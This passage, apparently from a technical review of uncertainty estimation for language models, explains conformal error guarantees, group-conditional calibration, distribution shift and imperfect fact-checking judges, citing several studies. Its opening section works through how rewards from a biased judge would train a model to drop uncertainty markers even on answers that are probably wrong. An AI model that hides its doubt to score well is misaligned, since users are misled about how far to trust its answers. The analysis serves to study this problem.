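Goren and colleagues note that earlier researchers studying chatbots and factual questions told human or automatic judges to favour more specific responses. A model that gave a broader answer because it was uncertain would lose points under such instructions, even if that answer were true.

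The bias matters more when developers use the grades for training. Suppose a model earns a point whenever GPT-4o accepts its answer, and GPT-4o behaves as it did in this test. It accepted 92.7% of right answers and 17.9% of wrong ones without markers, and 73.7% and 11.4% with markers of doubt. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected rewards are

- without a marker: 0.927p + 0.179(1 − p)
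- with a marker: 0.737p + 0.114(1 − p).

The reward is higher without a marker for every value of p. At p = 0.1, for example, it is 0.25 without a marker and 0.18 with one. Training would therefore teach the model to leave out markers even when its answer is probably wrong.

*Reward models*, which learn to predict people's preferences and then score a model's answers during training, could have a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models may sound too convincing. The training may reflect people's preference for long, detailed explanations, or a model may simply generate the explanation that best supports the answer it has already written.

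Removing the judges' bias wouldn't by itself reward hedging. A judge that ignores uncertainty markers, as the human graders nearly did, gives an answer the same score with or without them, so it still rewards guessing. Honest markers improve a model's score only if the score depends on the stated confidence, as the logarithmic score in Band and colleagues' training does.

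## What the statistical guarantees do and do not promise

A conformal guarantee of "at most 10% errors" limits the average error rate over many questions like those in the calibration set, so an individual answer can still be less than 90% likely to be right. The methods also differ in how they count errors.

| Method | What a 10% limit applies to |
|---|---|
| Removing doubtful claims | Texts with any false claim left, as a share of all texts |
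| Conformal abstention | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions, including those the model declines |
| Conformal linguistic calibration | Answers that conflict with the reference, as a share of all questions |
| Selective abstraction | False claims, as a share of all the original claims, including removed ones |

The last row follows because Goren and colleagues count removing a claim as a correct outcome in their proof. If the method removes 20 of a text's 50 claims and 5 of the remaining 30 are false, the error rate is 10% by this count but 17% among the claims the user reads.

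### How an average hides the hard questions

Suppose that 90% of the questions are easy and the system answers 4% of them wrongly, while the other 10% are hard and it answers 64% of those wrongly. The overall error rate is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 64% = 3.6% + 6.4% = 10%.

The system meets its limit, but someone who asks only hard questions gets a wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time. Users can reasonably expect a 10% chance of error if they don't know how hard a question is, but they should expect a much higher chance if they know it is about an obscure person.

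Biographies show the same pattern. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia articles and grouped the people by their articles' views in one month. With a single threshold for everyone, the filtered biographies were substantially less reliable for obscure people. Only 1.5% of the people had fewer than 100 views, so even if every biography in that group broke the limit, the overall error rate would rise by at most 1.5 percentage points.

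In a similar study, *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) divided people in more ways. They used biographies of 8,541 people written by two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes such as sex, alone and in pairs. Conformal thresholds for whole biographies had almost exactly the intended coverage overall, but within groups they missed it by up to 10 percentage points on average. Some of this error is due to chance. In a group with 50 test biographies and a 90% target, measured coverage would typically be about 3 points off even if the true coverage were exactly 90%.

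Confidence scores for single claims had the same problem. Liu and Wu corrected Llama's scores with Platt scaling, the formula described earlier for adjusting average confidence. Afterward, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy (the square root of the average squared gap) was about 1.5 percentage points overall, but 24 points in the worst group.

### Guarantees for groups

A 90% guarantee for every individual question would be ideal, but earlier work cited by Cherian and colleagues shows that no method can usefully offer one without strong assumptions about the data. A new question may be unlike any in the calibration set, and the model may always be wrong on questions of that kind. To guarantee 90% even then, a method would have to withhold nearly everything.

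A developer can instead choose the groups for which the guarantee must hold. Let K be 1 if an output meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(X) be a weight that depends on the question X. The method ensures that

E[f(X) × (K − 0.9)] = 0

for every weight f in a chosen collection, where E is the average over new questions. If f is 1 for all questions, this is the ordinary average guarantee. In the example above, easy questions contribute 0.9 × (0.96 − 0.9) = 0.054 and hard ones 0.1 × (0.36 − 0.9) = −0.054, so the sum is zero and the condition holds. If f is 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, only the −0.054 remains, and the condition fails. Including that second weight in the collection forces the method to protect the hard questions separately.

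When groups don't overlap, the developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each, stricter for hard questions and looser for easy ones. Overlapping groups are more difficult because a change that helps politicians, for example, also affects women who are politicians.

One method that Liu and Wu tested starts with a single threshold, then corrects the group with the largest score, which is the group's share of the people times the square of its coverage error. Suppose that politicians are 20% of the people and have 80% coverage, while people born before 1900 are 5% and have 65% coverage. With a 90% target, the scores are 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002 and 0.05 × 0.25² ≈ 0.003, so the method first gives people born before 1900 their own threshold. It then recalculates the errors and repeats the process until it can make no further improvement.

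The other solution, which both papers use in some form, fits a formula for the threshold with a term for each group. For a 90% target, a calibration text that needs a stricter threshold than the formula gives adds a penalty of 0.9 times the difference, and one that could have had a looser threshold adds 0.1 times the difference. Raising every threshold by a small amount therefore reduces the penalty by 0.9 times that amount for each text of the first kind and increases it by 0.1 times that amount for each of the second. The total penalty is lowest when these changes balance, which happens when one text in ten needs a stricter threshold. The term for politicians changes only politicians' thresholds, so the same balance must hold among politicians, and likewise within every other group.

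Cherian and colleagues also include the new question in the fit, trying possible values for its unknown score. This step and a small random adjustment to the threshold together give an exact guarantee for each group. As with the basic method, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets.

In their biography test, which allowed at most three false claims per text, the group method held errors close to the target at every level of popularity. It kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Liu and Wu found that group methods reduced but did not eliminate coverage errors within groups for both models and all three confidence scores they tried. The improvement was greater for single claims, where the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst group fell from 24 to 8 percentage points. The scores also became more accurate across the whole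 dataset, so group information can help even a developer who cares only about the average.

A group guarantee is still an average within the group. "Medical questions" can include questions about common colds and rare genetic disorders, so the 4% and 64% example could apply there too. Smaller groups help, but each needs its own calibration examples. Cherian and colleagues also warn that using many groups can slow the calculation and reduce the number of claims kept.

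### Changing the promise instead of the text

A strict guarantee against false claims can require removing most of an answer. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee of no false claims required removing nearly the whole answer. They therefore developed a method that sets the probability separately for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. For the vaccine question, it kept almost the entire answer but lowered the guarantee to 63%.

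The probability stated with each answer expresses confidence in the whole text and comes with a calibration guarantee. Among similar questions, answers with stated probabilities between 60% and 65% should be free of false claims about 60% to 65% of the time. To get this guarantee, the developer uses one part of the labelled data to learn which probability suits each kind of question, and another to set the thresholds.

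Cherian and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with 2,354 calibration examples and 500 test questions in each of 100 random splits. The stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured rates. The method usually kept at least 70% of the claims. With a fixed guarantee of 90%, it kept an average of 24% of the claims using the standard confidence score and 39% using a score trained to keep more claims.

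The user gets a fuller answer but a much weaker guarantee. At 63%, more than a third of such answers contain at least one false claim, and the number doesn't show which claim is false. For vaccine advice, a user might prefer a shorter answer with a 90% guarantee, or no answer and a referral to a pharmacist.

Training a score to keep more claims can also shift errors onto hard cases. In an experiment with artificial data, Cherian and colleagues compared their training method with an earlier one that preserved only the average guarantee. The earlier method sometimes produced narrower ranges, but its coverage was extremely poor where the data varied most. The new method kept coverage nearly perfect by including the group conditions during training.

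### When the questions change

All of these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. If the share of hard questions in the earlier example rises from 10% to 30%, the error rate becomes 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 64% = 22%, although the model and its threshold have not changed.

Group guarantees still hold when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. If the error rate is 10% on each group, it is 10% for any mixture of the two. The framework that Cherian and colleagues use extends this to other changes in the mix of questions, as long as the developer specifies them in advance. It doesn't cover new kinds of questions or a rise in errors within a group, which could happen when a model's knowledge goes out of date. A developer who replaces the model also needs to recalibrate, because the old threshold was set using the old model's confidence scores.

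To test how well a threshold transfers to different questions, Goren and colleagues calibrated selective abstraction on LongFact's mix of subjects and applied the thresholds to the biographies in FactScore. The results were worse than on new LongFact questions, but the average error rate stayed broadly in line with the target, especially for strict targets. This is encouraging because the models made more errors on biographies than on LongFact.

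One possible explanation is that the method applies its threshold to confidence, not to the type of question. Suppose claims rated above 80 are false 5% of the time on both sets. If the biographies have more claims below 80, the method weakens or removes more of them, and the error rate among the rest can stay near 5%. But if claims rated above 80 are false 20% of the time in biographies, the old threshold leaves that 20% error rate in place.

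The test is limited evidence for wider use. It averages results across five models, so an error rate above the target for one could offset a rate below it for another. It also covers only one change, between two sets of factual questions that the same checker graded against Wikipedia. A hospital that calibrated a system on public health questions couldn't assume that the threshold would work for its patients' questions.

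### Who decides what is true

Conformal methods learn from labels, so they limit only the errors that the labeler detects. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that their guarantee holds for any definition of a supported claim, whether the labeler is an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact-checker. In their experiments, they counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors. Another annotator could reasonably have done the opposite and arrived at a different threshold.

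Let e be the true error rate, m the share of false claims that a judge accepts, and r the share of true claims that it rejects. The error rate according to the judge is then

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)r.

If a judge accepts 30% of false claims and never rejects a true one, a measured error rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 14%, so the guarantee allows more errors than it appears to. If a judge instead rejects 10% of true claims, even a perfect text has a measured error rate of 10%, and a developer has to remove or weaken true claims to reach a measured rate of 5%.

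Goren and colleagues compared the checker they used with human labels for 500 claims and report a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905. If "supported" is the positive class, about 8% of the claims the checker accepted were unsupported, and it rejected about 10% of the supported ones. These mistakes partly cancel out in the error rate, but the reader still sees the false claims that the checker accepted.

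Mistakes that the judge shares with the answering model are especially hard to detect. In the medical test by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Language models had also written some of the reference answers. The 63% for the vaccine answer therefore refers to how often GPT-3.5-Turbo would find no unsupported claim in comparable answers, not how often a doctor would find none. Goren and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring their checker to find evidence in Wikipedia, but the checker ran on gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models they tested.

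The judge's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. If the judge is as lenient as the one Jiang and colleagues used, the guarantee limits contradictions with the reference but doesn't ensure that an answer is informative.

A developer can estimate the effect of a judge's mistakes by having people check a sample of its decisions, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did for conformal abstention. The sample should include edited answers, since a judge that works well on exact dates may work less well on phrases such as "a double-digit rate".

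### Claims from the same text

If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims about one of them may be false. Such linked errors don't affect the proof by Mohri and Hashimoto, because they give each text a single score and assume only that the texts are exchangeable, so the claims within a text can depend on each other in any way. Cherian and colleagues likewise treat a question, its answer and all the labels as one example, and Liu and Wu do the same when they set thresholds for whole biographies. The problem doesn't arise for Jiang and colleagues, who calibrate on one answer per question.

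It does arise for selective abstraction, because the proof by Goren and colleagues treats individual claims as exchangeable. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 55 calibration biographies have 50 claims each and that every claim in a biography needs the same threshold. For a 10% target, the rank formula picks the 2,476th of the 2,750 claim scores, which belongs to the 50th biography when the 55 are ordered from least to most strict threshold. A new biography needs a threshold no stricter than this with probability 50/56, or 89.3%, so the average error rate is 10.7% instead of 10%.

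The average is only slightly too high. The wide variation between calibration sets described earlier is a greater problem. Goren and colleagues underestimate this variation because they calculate the margin around the target as if every claim were independent.

Mohri and Hashimoto show how to tolerate some false claims without this problem. A developer can require, for example, that at least 95% of the claims be true in at least 90% of texts. Each text again gets one score, the lowest threshold at which the text meets the 95% standard and keeps meeting it at every stricter threshold. The proof works as before. In their experiments, though, relaxing the standard brought only small gains.

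Logical dependence between claims is a separate problem because it affects what counts as a correct text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) also required each claim's supporting steps to be present. Under this requirement, thresholds that ignored the links between claims missed the target.

Their own method met the target, but it relies on GPT-4o to map the links, and they can't ensure every map is valid. They also leave "deducible" formally undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. This guarantee, too, depends on who labels the calibration examples.

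### What calibration adds to an ordinary threshold

Defenders of conformal methods can reply that the usual alternative guarantees even less. If a developer tells a model to include only claims it is 90% sure of, nobody knows how many of those claims are false until someone checks. Calibration requires that check and uses the result to set a limit on the error rate. An uncalibrated threshold is just as vulnerable to hard topics, changing questions and unreliable judges, and its average error rate has not been measured.

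The average guarantee also holds when the confidence scores are poor. Suppose every text has nine true claims and one false one, and the confidence scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. To remove the false claim from 90% of texts, the threshold must be about 0.9, which also removes about 90% of the true claims and leaves about one per text. With perfect scores, all nine would remain. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold can be so high that outputs are uninformative or empty. Cherian and colleagues note that with the method that adjusts the probability for each question, poor scores can instead make the stated probability too low to be useful.

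This reply is right about the average, but it doesn't answer the objection about hard questions, because the system with error rates of 4% and 64% also has a valid average guarantee. Two systems with the same 10% limit may not be equally good, so a user comparing them also needs to know how much information each one keeps and how often each is wrong on the user's own kind of question.
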